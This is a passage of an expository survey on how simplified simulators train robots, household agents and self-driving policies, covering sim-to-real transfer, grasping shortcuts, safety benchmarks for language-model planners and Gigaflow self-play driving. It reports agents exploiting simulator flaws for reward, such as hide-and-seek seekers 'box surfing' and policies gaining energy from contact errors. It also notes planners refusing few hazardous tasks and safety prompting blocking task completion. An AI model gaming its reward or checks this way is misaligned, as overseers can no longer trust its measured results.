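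### A wider range of simulated hands

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran the 2018 policy after changing both the hand and the simulator, and its median score on the real hand fell from 13 to 2. The original randomization ranges had taken months to tune by hand on the old hardware.

Their remedy was automatic domain randomisation. Training starts in a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real hand. Occasionally, the algorithm sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well enough and narrows if it does badly, so the simulator becomes more varied only as fast as the policy can handle. The policy learned more slowly when the group trained it with wide ranges from the start.

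The table compares policies on the block task. The simulated tests used the hand-set ranges from 2018, and each real median comes from ten trials.

| Policy | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original tests | 50 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, changed hand | 50 | 2 |
| New policy, hand-set ranges | 50 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 50 | 11.5 |
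| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 50 | 42 |

All five policies had a median of 50 in simulation, which was also the maximum, so the simulated test did not distinguish good policies from useless ones. Kadian and colleagues found the same problem with sliding robots, but here the simulator computed contacts and torques in detail. A harder simulated test might have separated the policies.

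Akkaya and colleagues combined randomisation with a careful model of the hand, which stayed the same from trial to trial and could be measured. In the real fingers, the two outer joints bend one after the other, but in the 2018 simulator they moved together. The group added simulated tendons and pulleys to reproduce the real motion and fitted the model to recordings, which improved performance significantly. They modelled the Rubik's cube only roughly, as 26 pieces, let the simulator vary that model, and left most of the cube's complicated friction to randomisation. Jakobi had divided his minimal simulations in much the same way.

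An ordinary computer program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only carried out the moves. In the test, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns and 17 changes of grip, which is as hard as solving the cube from that scramble. The best policy completed the sequence in 2 of 10 trials when sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces, and in none with cameras alone. By then, training on the cube had used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

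### Corrections from a humanoid's own movements

Randomisation reduces agility, because a policy that must work on many possible robots tends to be cautious on each of them. A robot that has to leap and land on one foot cannot be very cautious. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used some randomisation in initial training and then corrected the simulator with recordings of the real robot.

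The researchers used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 metres tall with 23 joints in their setup. They filmed people jumping, kicking and balancing, converted the films into robot movements and trained a policy in simulation to imitate each movement. They then ran the policies on the real robot and recorded its motion with cameras and onboard sensors.

The correction acts on the policy's commands. Let s be the robot's state, a the command and d(s, a) the learned correction. The aim is

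simulator(s, a + d(s, a)) ≈ real robot(s, a).

To train d, the simulated robot is placed in a recorded real state and given the recorded command plus a correction from d. The reward is higher when the result is closer to the real robot's recorded next state and when the correction is smaller. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, d learns to weaken the commands, so the simulated robot also fails to jump, like the real one. The policy then trains further in this corrected simulator. It runs on the real robot without d because its commands now suit the real motors.

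ASTRA, the method for correcting a soccer robot's simulator, changes the predicted next state instead. Gao and colleagues tested a correction of this kind, using a second physics engine in place of the real world. They replayed one second of movement and measured how far the simulated body parts were from their true positions. The average error was 80.8 millimetres without a correction, 68.1 when a network corrected the state and 37.9 when it corrected the command. The group attributes the state correction's weakness to overfitting, with errors that grew over time. Correcting the command probably helps because the physics engine still computes the body's next movement. A network that changes the state directly can produce motions that no torque could cause.

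The more conventional remedy is to adjust the simulator's masses and motor settings to match the recordings more closely. This reduced the replay error only slightly, to 77.6 millimetres. For the hardest movements, policies trained in simulators adjusted this way transferred slightly worse than policies trained without any adjustment, with errors of 165 millimetres compared with 148. A simulator can fit the data as well as its parameters allow and still have errors that impair transfer.

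The group estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded movements, but the jumps overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. The group therefore collected 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, where the G1 has a mechanical linkage that simulators represent poorly. This reduced the average position error from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a celebration that involves balancing on one leg and was not in the correction's training data.

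These results support the correction, but they cover only two movements. On the real robot, the group compared the corrected policy only with the original one, so the evidence that it outperforms other kinds of correction comes from tests between simulators.

Gao and colleagues wanted accurate physics, but they still broke its rules to make learning easier. At first, a policy that tried to jump usually fell, so it learned to stay on the ground to avoid the penalty for a bad landing. The group therefore started many episodes mid-movement, with the robot already in the air. They also let the robot stray up to 1.5 metres from the intended motion at first, then gradually reduced the limit to 0.3 metres. Like the oversized soccer robots, these changes gave the policy experience it could not yet get by itself.

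### How much of the speed argument remains

Truong and colleagues left out leg physics partly because it was slow to simulate. Their A1 policies trained at about 1,900 times real time without simulated legs and about 100 times real time with them.

A good physics engine can be much faster. In 2019, the ANYmal simulator ran at about 1,000 times real time on one desktop computer, including the actuator network. If the A1's leg physics had run at that speed and its computing time were added to the kinematic version's, the combined simulation would have run at about 650 times real time. The physics would then have slowed training by a factor of three instead of 20. This estimate is rough because the two robots ran in different settings and collisions with furniture are harder to compute than steps on open ground.

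Since then, physics engines have moved to graphics processors. Aljalbout and colleagues report that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, and credit this with major advances in walking, agile flight and manipulation. *Isaac Gym* (2021) reproduces OpenAI's block task in such an engine. Computing time is therefore a much weaker reason to leave forces out of a simulator for walking robots than it was in 2022.

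Training time also depends on how much experience the agent needs. For the block, randomisation multiplied that amount by about 33, and a faster engine does not change that factor. Simulating contact between many small parts also takes a lot of computation. OpenAI's 2018 system produced about two years of experience an hour on 6,144 processor cores, or only about three times real time per core, though the cores also had to run the policy.

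Abstract simulators benefit from graphics processors too, as the five-minute training runs in *FlashNav* show. Whatever the hardware, their coarser actions also leave fewer decisions between an action and its reward. For a navigation task with a good low-level controller, this is now a better reason for leaving the legs out of the simulation than the saving in computation.

### Exploits in detailed physics

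A detailed simulator has more rules for an agent to exploit during training, and a faster simulator lets the agent search them for longer. Contact is a common weak point because many engines detect it only at fixed time steps and push overlapping objects apart as if a spring were between them.

Suppose an engine checks for contact 100 times a second, and a one-kilogram foot moves towards the floor at 3 metres per second. The foot travels 3 centimetres per step, so it can be just above the floor at one check and 3 centimetres inside it at the next. A real floor would slow the foot as it pressed in, but the simulator applies no force until the second check, when the spring it uses to model contact is already compressed by 3 centimetres. With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the spring holds 9 joules, in addition to the foot's 4.5 joules of kinetic energy. Even if the engine computes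 the rest of the bounce exactly, the foot leaves the floor at 5.2 metres per second. A policy rewarded for jumping high could learn to time its stamps to gain this extra energy. Shorter time steps and damping reduce the problem, but shorter steps also slow the simulator.

A well-known exploit came from the rule for moving an agent. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders earned a reward while all of them were out of sight, and the seekers earned one when they could see a hider. The agents could grab boxes and ramps or lock them in place. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in over ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before the seekers could move.

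The seekers eventually found another way into the shelter. They brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it across the floor, which the researchers called box surfing. The agents were spheres without legs that moved by applying a force directly to their own bodies, and the simulator allowed this even when they weren't touching the ground. Grabbing an object bound it to the agent, so an agent could grab the box underneath it and move both forward by pushing itself. A person standing on a box cannot do this, because pulling the box forward pushes the person back equally hard.

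The engine computed the box's collisions and friction in detail, but the exploit came from an abstraction within the engine, which moved agents with a force instead of legs. Baker and colleagues report that agents also exploited inaccuracies in the physics itself, and that some hiders escaped from the play area behind a screen of boxes.

Box surfing appeared only after 380 million episodes. The hiders had learned to lock the ramps after about 110 million, and the researchers had expected that to be the last new strategy. If they had stopped training there, they would have had no sign that their movement rule was faulty.

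## Household robots trained on commands such as "pick up the cup"

Many household simulators handle grasping much as the hide-and-seek simulator did, where grabbing a box bound it to the agent. If the hand is near an object when the agent gives the command, the object attaches to the hand and stays there until the agent lets go. The simulator doesn't compute how the fingers press on the object or whether it slips. This lets researchers study long chores without first solving the problems OpenAI had with its robot hand, but it removes much of what can go wrong when a robot carries something.

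### Attaching instead of gripping

*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, to do household chores. The policy moves the hand by up to 1.5 cm at a time, 30 times a second, and outputs one extra number for the gripper. If that number is positive and the empty hand is within 15 cm of an object, the nearest object snaps into the gripper and cannot slide out. A negative number releases the object, and the simulator computes how it falls.

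Habitat 2.0 can simulate the contact between gripper and object, but the researchers left this out of their tasks. They argued that grasping is a hard research problem in its own right and should mature on fixed arms before anyone combines it with chores across a whole apartment. The robot still has to reach the object without hitting things too hard. In a test of picking up single objects, a trained policy succeeded in 91.7% of episodes with familiar objects and furniture, and in 52.7% with unfamiliar furniture, some of which left the arm little room.

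The simulator also gains speed by moving the robot's base kinematically and skipping the physics of distant objects. On eight graphics processors, it ran at about 850 times real time when the robot waved its arm in the middle of a living room, and at about 257 times real time when the robot interacted with a fridge.

The grasping rule seems quite forgiving. Policies without a camera, which received only the object's coordinates and the robot's own joint positions, still picked up the right object in 78% of episodes. Szot and colleagues found that these policies felt their way towards the object, moving the arm slowly to keep collision forces low. They exceeded the force limit twice as often as policies with cameras and picked up the wrong object three times as often. The 15 cm rule probably helped a good deal, because the hand never had to find a handle or close around anything. On a real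 counter, an arm groping for a full cup would probably knock it over.

### A cup of tea in four simulators

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of hot tea from the kitchen counter to a table where someone is sitting.

In a text simulator, the agent reads a description of the room and types commands, and the program returns a sentence describing the result of each one. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses a simulator with ten commands: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. Moving a cup of tea from the counter to the table takes four steps: go to the counter, take the cup, go to the table, put the cup on the table.

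A symbolic simulator stores facts such as "cup on counter" and "cup is hot". Each command has conditions and effects. To take the cup, the robot must be at the counter with an empty hand, and the command then replaces "cup on counter" with "robot holds cup". Text simulators often run on such facts too, so they differ from symbolic ones mainly in what the agent reads. A designer who added the fact "tea is spilled" would also have to write a rule for when it becomes true. Because the state includes no speeds or angles, that rule can only be a fixed probability or a condition on other facts.

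With attach-on-contact grasping, the robot moves through three-dimensional space, so it can bump into a chair or stop where its arm can't reach the cup. But once the cup is attached, it follows the hand at any speed and tilt. Habitat 2.0 doesn't simulate liquids, and its chores count an object as delivered if its centre is within 15 cm of the target, in any orientation, even upside down.

A full-contact simulator computes the forces in the grip. Suppose the full cup has a mass of 0.4 kg, so it weighs about 3.9 newtons, and the coefficient of friction between fingers and cup is 0.5. Two fingers that each press with force N can support a weight of 2 × 0.5 × N, so each must press with at least 3.9 newtons, and harder if the robot lifts the cup quickly. A paper cup may buckle if they press much harder than that.

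If the simulator includes liquids, it can also compute when the tea will spill. Under a steady sideways acceleration of *a* m/s², the surface of the tea tilts to a slope of *a*/9.8. In a cup with a radius of 4 cm, the tea rises by 4 × *a*/9.8 cm at the edge. If the cup is filled to 1 cm below the rim, the tea spills at about 2.5 m/s². A robot moving at 1 m/s decelerates at that rate if it stops in 0.4 seconds. Real tea also sloshes, so it may spill sooner.

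| Version | Grip force | Spilling | Heat | Person in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Missing | Only as a scripted event | The word "hot" | Only if the description mentions one |
| Symbolic | Missing | A fact set by a rule | A fact that lasts until a rule removes it | A fact such as "person at table", with no path or reach |
| Attach on contact | Missing | Missing unless the simulator adds liquids | Usually missing | At most a moving obstacle |
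| Full contact | Computed | Computed if the simulator includes liquids | Needs a separate model | Needs a model of how people move and react |

The last column is a problem at every level. Habitat 2.0 saves time by assuming that only the robot can push things, so no person could bump its arm. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) introduced a simulator with liquids, cloth and other soft materials, but still describes simulating people realistically as extremely challenging and an open area of research.

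### Learning in text before acting in a house

Despite these omissions, the most abstract version can teach an agent something useful. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) paired scenes from a 3D household simulator with text games that contain the same rooms and objects. It had six types of task, such as heating a potato and putting it on the counter, with 3,553 tasks for training, 140 for testing in familiar rooms and 134 for testing in new ones.

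The BUTLER agent has three parts. A text policy chooses commands, an object detector turns the camera image into sentences listing what is visible, and a controller uses a ready-made map of the room to turn each command into small movements. Only the text policy trains in the text game.

Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning, which failed. The policy had to compose each command piece by piece, and they estimated the chance that a random ten-piece command would be valid at about 7 in 10⁴⁴, so the policy almost never earned a reward. Coarse actions shorten a task, but they don't help trial and error if the agent must first discover which actions exist. They then trained the policy to imitate a rule-based expert, which supplied the right command in situations the policy itself had reached. Policies trained this way succeeded in 10% of tasks in new rooms of the 3D house,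 compared with 5% for policies trained on an equally large fixed set of demonstrations. In familiar rooms, the figures were 19% and 6%.

To find out whether training in text worked better than training in the 3D house, researchers trained policies for 50,000 episodes in each environment and tested all of them in the house. During testing, the agent had perfect object detection and a controller that teleported it between locations.

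| Trained in | Episodes per second | Success in familiar rooms (%) | Success in new rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D house | 0.9 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Text | 6.1 | 27.1 | 34.3 |
| Text 75% of the time, 3D house 25% | 0.7 | 21.4 | 23.1 |

At these speeds, text training took a little over two hours and 3D training took more than 15. Unlike the policies in the Spot experiment, these all had the same amount of practice, so extra practice cannot explain the text policy's lead in new rooms. Shridhar and colleagues think that the policy trained in the 3D house overfitted to its rooms, while the text policy could learn the tasks without failed movements interfering.

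However, this lead is somewhat uncertain. The difference, 46 successes against 31 in 134 tasks, would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and each figure is the policy's best result during training. The 3D policy's lead in familiar rooms, 47 successes against 38 in 140 tasks, could easily be due to chance.

The text policies also did much worse outside the text game. The best policy for all six task types succeeded in 35% of new-room tasks in text, 26% in the 3D house with perfect detection and teleporting, and 10% with BUTLER's real detector and controller. Part of the first drop occurs because the text game ignores size, so it lets the agent put a large pot in a microwave that is too small for it. Policies trained only on cooling tasks fell from 91% to 27% in the same move from text to the 3D house. Over all six types, though, the larger loss came from seeing and moving, which the text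 game leaves out.

Even the 3D house was an abstract simulator. To pick something up, the agent issued a single command and indicated the object in the camera image. Shridhar and colleagues also left out tasks that involve slicing or portable containers such as bowls, so no agent had to carry a full cup. The experiment shows transfer from one abstract simulator to a somewhat less abstract one, but provides little evidence about real kitchens.

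Reinforcement learning has since worked in the text game with language models that can already write commands. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (Feng et al., 2025) reported success in about 90% of tasks.

### Why a correct plan can fail in a home

Szot and colleagues gave their robot a perfect planner, which broke each chore into separately trained skills such as "open drawer" and "pick". The robot still often failed when it ran the skills in sequence, because one skill could leave the robot or the room in a state that the next could not handle. The robot might stop in a bad place for reaching the bowl, open the drawer only partway, or knock an object out of reach. As in the earlier problem with the abstraction map, the planner treats a half-open drawer and a fully open one as the same state, "open", even though they need different actions.

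*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) tested household robots both in simulation and in a real three-room apartment. The robot had to move a named object from one piece of furniture to another. In simulation, the object snapped to the gripper if it was visible and within 80 cm of the gripper. The real robot, a Hello Robot Stretch, used a hand-designed program to grasp the object.

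The group also tried a stricter rule in simulation that required the arm to come near the object without touching anything else. A simple grasping program reached the object 79% of the time, but only 47% of the time without a collision. About four in ten successful reaches would have counted under the snapping rule despite a collision. Even the stricter rule doesn't check whether the fingers could hold the object.

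In the real apartment, the robot with learned skills found the object in 14 of 20 episodes, picked it up in 9 and completed the task in 4. A version with hand-written skills completed 3. Failed grasps were clearly a problem, but it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the difficulty came from what the simulator left out. In simulation, which required no grip, the learned skills picked up 92% of the objects they found when object recognition was perfect, but only 47% with the real robot's recognition software.

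Success in simulation with that software was 0.4%, compared with 20% on the real robot. The simulated homes were much larger than the real apartment, which probably accounts for much of the difference. An abstract simulator can be harder than reality if the details it keeps are difficult enough. But the comparison doesn't show how the grasping rule affected success, because the homes and the conditions for success also differed.

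Other teams also struggled with the HomeRobot task, even with the snapping rule. Sixty-one teams entered the 2023 competition, and the winner completed 10.8% of the simulated tasks, according to *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024). Only seven teams beat the original baselines.

More detailed simulators also have problems. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) suggested that results in its simulated homes had high potential to carry over to real robots, but put off testing this until after the pandemic. Its successor, *BEHAVIOR-1K*, tested the same policies on a real robot in a mock apartment and in a digital copy of that apartment. It listed noise in the robot's sensing and movement as something still to add to the simulation, and judged its 1,000 activities to be beyond the AI methods of the time. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which used 50 of these activities, scored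 26% on a measure that gives partial credit. Success in the text version of a chore is therefore a poor guide to success in a version with physical contact, although the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring.

### Judging safety from symbols

A language model can now write a household robot's plan from an instruction and a description of the room. The plan is a list of commands such as "pick up the cup". It can be dangerous even if every command in it is valid. For example, the robot might be told to put a metal fork in a microwave and switch the microwave on.

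A symbolic simulator does not model sparks or fire, but a test can still catch a robot that microwaves a fork. The test's designer writes a rule that marks a plan as unsafe if "fork in microwave" and "microwave on" are true together at any point. Some hazards depend on the order of events. A lit stove is normal during cooking but dangerous once the robot has left the room. A test that checks only the final state would miss a stove that burned unattended for an hour before the robot came back to turn it off.

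*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has 750 tasks that cover ten kinds of hazard to people and property, along with safe tasks for comparison. Results are judged from the simulator's state and by a language model that assesses the plan. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions. In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 388 risks that arise during ordinary chores, across 161 scenarios, and checked whether the planner took a precaution at the right time, before or after the risky step. They found that the leading models of the time lacked this awareness, and that prompting them to reason about safety helped but often kept them from finishing the task.

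A test that measures how often an agent refuses dangerous tasks should also include safe ones, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would look perfect. An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. A planner that tries to microwave a fork but can't find one does no harm in the test, and it would become more dangerous if its search improved.

A robot that carries the tea slowly around the person's chair gets the same result on such a test as one that swings it over the person's lap and stops abruptly, because both carry out the same four commands and produce the same facts. The test also can't detect a grip that crushes the cup, a hand that traps someone's fingers against the table, or a person who stands up just as the arm passes. All of these depend on forces, distances or timing within a command.

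Symbols can also raise false alarms. If no rule ever removes the fact "cup is hot", the test will treat tea that has stood for two hours as a burn hazard. The designer can add rules for cooling, for spilling or for people near the robot's path, but each new rule covers only a hazard that someone has already thought of. (A later section, on aircraft, returns to tests that share the omissions of the model used in training.)

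*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on attacks and defences for robots and other physical agents. It divides these systems into layers for perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and agentic functions such as memory and tool use. It warns that a fault in one layer can spread to the next, so that a misclassified object leads to an unsafe plan and then a dangerous movement. A symbolic test covers the planning but not the movement, and it also misses the misclassification if it gives the planner a correct list of objects.

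The survey also shows how much research on physical danger relies on virtual tests. Its table of attacks on visual perception classes 14 as physical, such as altered road signs. It lists real-world data for four of these, a simulator for five, and only image collections for the other five. The table may not record every experiment, and many of the attacks concern cars.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Safactory* (2025) ranks safety tests in five levels and places tests in executable environments well above question-and-answer tests, because they make the consequences of an agent's actions observable. A household simulator, however, shows only the consequences it represents. If it doesn't model liquid, running a plan that involves tea reveals no more about spilling than reading the plan would.

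### When contact gets in the way of a test

Testing planners at this level is useful because many of their mistakes don't depend on physical contact. For example, putting a fork in the microwave is wrong however firmly the robot grips it. A text or symbolic simulator can run thousands of such plans with little compute, and because objects can't slip in it, a failure suggests that the planner made a mistake.

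Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage*, make a related argument about software that supervises robots controlled by language models. The software checks each command against permissions and safety rules and keeps a log. To test it, they had a simulated arm carry a cup to a tray 1,000 times, with the same script and random seed. When the simulator attached the cup to the gripper during the carry, all 1,000 logs were identical. When it computed the contact forces instead, the runs produced 584 different logs, and the most common one appeared only seven times. Shorter time steps did not help.

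If a log changes from run to run, an engineer can't easily tell whether the supervising software or the simulated grip caused the change. Attaching the cup to the gripper instead of simulating the grip removes this doubt, but it didn't save time, since a run took about 3.4 seconds either way. Differences between the logs may overstate how much contact disturbed the software's decisions, because the logs seem to record the cup's position to the nearest millimetre and could differ even if every decision was the same.

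Qin and colleagues recommend attaching the cup to the gripper only for demonstrations, teaching and testing the supervising software. They call it harmful for training manipulation policies, measuring grip or slip, and checking whether a policy will work on a real robot. They write that a simulator with an attached cup cannot show whether a real gripper would keep hold of it.

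## Cars trained in traffic made of boxes and lines

Unlike a robot that carries a cup, a car should touch nothing but the road, so a driving simulator can count any contact between vehicles as a failure and skip the physics of the crash. Object-level simulators also reduce every car, cyclist and pedestrian to a rectangle on a map, and lanes, road edges and stop lines to rows of short line segments. Instead of camera images, the policy receives a list of numbers with the position, size, direction and speed of nearby rectangles and the positions of nearby lines.

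*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that represents traffic as boxes and lines. The policy was trained without human driving data, yet it beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia later tried a similar approach with fewer resources, and its policies did much worse. The group traced some of the failures to missing physics and others to badly written rules.

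### How Gigaflow moves a car

Gigaflow treats each vehicle as a bicycle whose front wheel steers and whose wheels never skid. Every 0.3 seconds in training, the policy chooses one of 12 actions, each of which changes the forward and sideways acceleration by a set amount. The simulator works out the new speed and moves the vehicle, represented as a rectangle, along an arc. It then checks whether the rectangle has touched another one or left the road. The map supplies the car's elevation, so a car on a bridge doesn't collide with one passing underneath.

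Pedestrians in Gigaflow move by the same rule as cars, so a pedestrian is in effect a very small car that can turn tightly but can't step sideways. *SHRED* (2026) introduced a simulator that gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rules of motion.

### Learning among copies

Gigaflow trains its drivers through self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. One neural network drives up to 150 road users in a Gigaflow world and learns from the experience of each. Every driver has to reach random points on the map. At first they leave their lanes and crash. As they improve, so does the traffic around them, and they learn to merge, take turns at a blocked road and turn left across oncoming cars.

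Identical drivers could learn to rely on each other's good manners. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore gave each driver different reward weights at the start of every episode. For a collision at speed v, in metres per second, a driver receives

−(c + 0.1·v),

where c is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, a collision costs the most reckless driver 1 point and the most careful one 4. Other random weights apply to running red lights, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration and driving against the traffic. Each driver knows its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to be ready for a car that ignores a red light. For testing, the group can choose cautious weights without retraining the network.

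The group also temporarily blinded up to 5% of drivers to other vehicles and had up to 10% brake hard at random moments. They excluded these drivers' experience from the training data, so the policy learned to avoid inattentive drivers but did not practise driving when its own view of the traffic failed.

Red lights in Gigaflow last at most ten seconds, a deliberate inaccuracy. Rewards lose value with delay, so a long wait could make running the light worthwhile. The policy still waited at the longer red lights that sometimes appeared in the benchmarks.

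### What 1.6 billion kilometres cost

Gigaflow ran 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, about 360,000 times faster than real time. The full training run took under ten days and covered about 9,500 years of driving. Computing for the run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometres. A simulator that rendered camera images for every driver could not have come close to these figures.

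Most driving is uneventful, and the policy learns little from it. The group therefore discarded about 80% of the recorded steps, those where the chosen action turned out about as well as the network had predicted. This more than doubled the speed of training. A policy trained on all the steps also scored lower on one of the benchmarks, even after it had stopped improving.

As accidents became rarer, faults in the simulator caused a larger share of them. The simulator counted some cars as having left the road when they drove over gaps less than a millimetre wide between two pieces of the map. The group trained many policies, watched videos of their accidents and fixed the errors they found. Even with hardly any physics, the simulator needed a lot of debugging before its accident rate was meaningful.

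### Results on other simulators

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA is a driving simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics than the training simulator, and its routes are one to three kilometres long. Scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded real traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds. All scores in the table are out of 100.

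| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best other system compared |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers devised one from the distance driven and the share of scenes without an accident. The CARLA results are a weaker test of how the policy handles new maps than the nuPlan and Waymax results, because the policy trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps but not on the real streets in the other two benchmarks.

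Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that the policy drove among human drivers in these real-world scenes. The other cars did start where human drivers had been, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled their speed:

acceleration = a·(1 − (v/v0)⁴ − (s*/s)²).

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v is its speed, v0 is its target speed, s is the gap to the car in front and s* is the target gap. In nuPlan these cars follow the centre of the lane, and in Waymax they follow the path a human took. They brake for a car ahead, but they can't swerve, wave someone through or misjudge a gap as a person might.

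The group reviewed every collision on these two benchmarks. In 1,118 nuPlan scenes, the policy had 15 collisions, and they judged that none was the policy's fault. In Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and they blamed the policy for five. Most of the others happened because a car controlled by a formula hit it or because the scene began with two rectangles already overlapping. Collision rates this low are evidently noisy in Waymax, since the benchmark counts the recorded human drivers as colliding in 0.61% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for the policy.

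### Three million kilometres between incidents

The best-known Gigaflow result comes from a separate test in Gigaflow itself, where the policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Incidents include collisions and leaving the road. For comparison, the group cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco.

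The figure comes entirely from simulation. The simulator gave each driver the exact positions and speeds of up to 40 nearby vehicles, without the errors a camera could introduce. Conditions were also easier than in training. The group removed the random errors in the cars' motion, used ordinary traffic lights and had the policy make 15 decisions a second. They also made other vehicles appear 10 cm larger to the policy so it kept a wider margin. All 50 drivers in each world ran the same policy with the same cautious weights.

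The Waymax results show how much these conditions may matter. The 44,097 scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total, so five at-fault collisions is about one per 20 hours of driving. The self-play figure is thousands of times better. Part of the difference is that the recorded scenes include merges, left turns and other difficult moments, and the group found contributing causes even in the five collisions. But the policy also had to deal with drivers other than itself. A very low accident rate among cautious copies shows that they drive safely around each other, which is useful for simulating traffic, but it is weak evidence of how safely one such car would drive among people.

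Short scenes also make accident rates look low. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used one graphics processor for one day to train a much smaller policy on recorded Waymo scenes. In scenes not used in training, 99.8% of the cars reached their goals and 0.44% collided. The scenes last nine seconds, so even if every car drove for all nine seconds, this would be about one collision per 34 minutes of driving.

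### Driving like a person

The Gigaflow policy scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded human traffic. Recorded human driving scored 0.72, the best learned models about 0.66, and a policy that never moves 0.50. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the policy's behaviour surprisingly human-like, but it scored well below the recorded drivers on speed, at 0.26 against 0.56.

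Self-play policies can drive differently from humans, which matters because people expect certain behaviour from other drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence as one of the main obstacles to real-world use. Copies of one policy can settle on any convention that works among themselves, including one that no human driver would recognise. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) address the problem by adding a small amount of human driving data to self-play.

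### The same approach on a map of Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu. They built on PufferDrive, an openly available object-level simulator, and trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes.

In early experiments, the cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds. The reason lies in the bicycle rule. With 2.7 metres between the axles and the wheels turned by 10 degrees, a car follows a circle with a radius of about 15 metres, however fast it is going. At 60 km/h, this requires a sideways acceleration of about 18 m/s². Tyres with a friction coefficient of μ can provide at most μ × 9.8 m/s², so the highest possible speed on a bend of radius r is

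√(μ × 9.8 × r).

For this bend, the limit is about 44 km/h with μ = 1 and 37 km/h with μ = 0.7.

Sisask and colleagues added this limit to the simulator. A car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide, and each car has its own μ between 0.7 and 1.3, which the policy can't observe. The range is reasonable for summer driving, but grip is much lower on snow and ice. Gigaflow's cars could not have learned the same trick, because its designers had capped sideways acceleration at 4 m/s². Both groups fixed the problem with a simple limit, without simulating tyres or suspension.

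The second physics problem appeared when Sisask and colleagues moved their policies to CARLA. In PufferDrive, a steering or acceleration command had the same effect on every car. CARLA's cars respond in more complicated ways, so the policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. They therefore multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1 during training. After that, the policies could drive in CARLA. One of the two networks had no memory and couldn't estimate the factors, so it probably learned to correct its steering continually. Domain randomisation suits this problem well because the factors stay constant during a drive.

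### A score of 30 against 93

Even with these fixes, the Tartu policies scored far below Gigaflow's. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route a car completes by a factor that falls with each offence. The first four rows of the table cover the official test routes.

| | Tartu, network with memory | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Route completed (%) | 56 | 84 | 97 |
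| Factor for offences | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Red-light offences, CARLA's rate | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Collisions in Waymax (% of scenes) | 4.32 | 2.20 | 0.43 |
| Parameters in the network | 596,000 | 638,000 | 6 million |
| Driving experience (years) | 630 | 57 | 9,500 |
| Training maps | Tartu | Tartu | Altered CARLA maps |

The Tartu Transformer, a neural network that weighs the parts of its input against one another, lost most of its points on these routes for offences. If it had kept its 84% completion but matched Gigaflow's factor of 0.95, it would have scored about 80. It was good at avoiding other vehicles, with a collision rate broadly similar to Gigaflow's across the three sets of CARLA routes.

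The two projects differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why Gigaflow did better. Gigaflow's network was about ten times larger and had 15 to 170 times as much experience. It had also trained on the maps used for the test, while the Tartu policies sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns, probably because they had never encountered such turns. Sisask and colleagues found that larger networks made little difference in preliminary experiments, but they still suggest longer training and larger networks as one way forward.

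### Red lights that cover one lane

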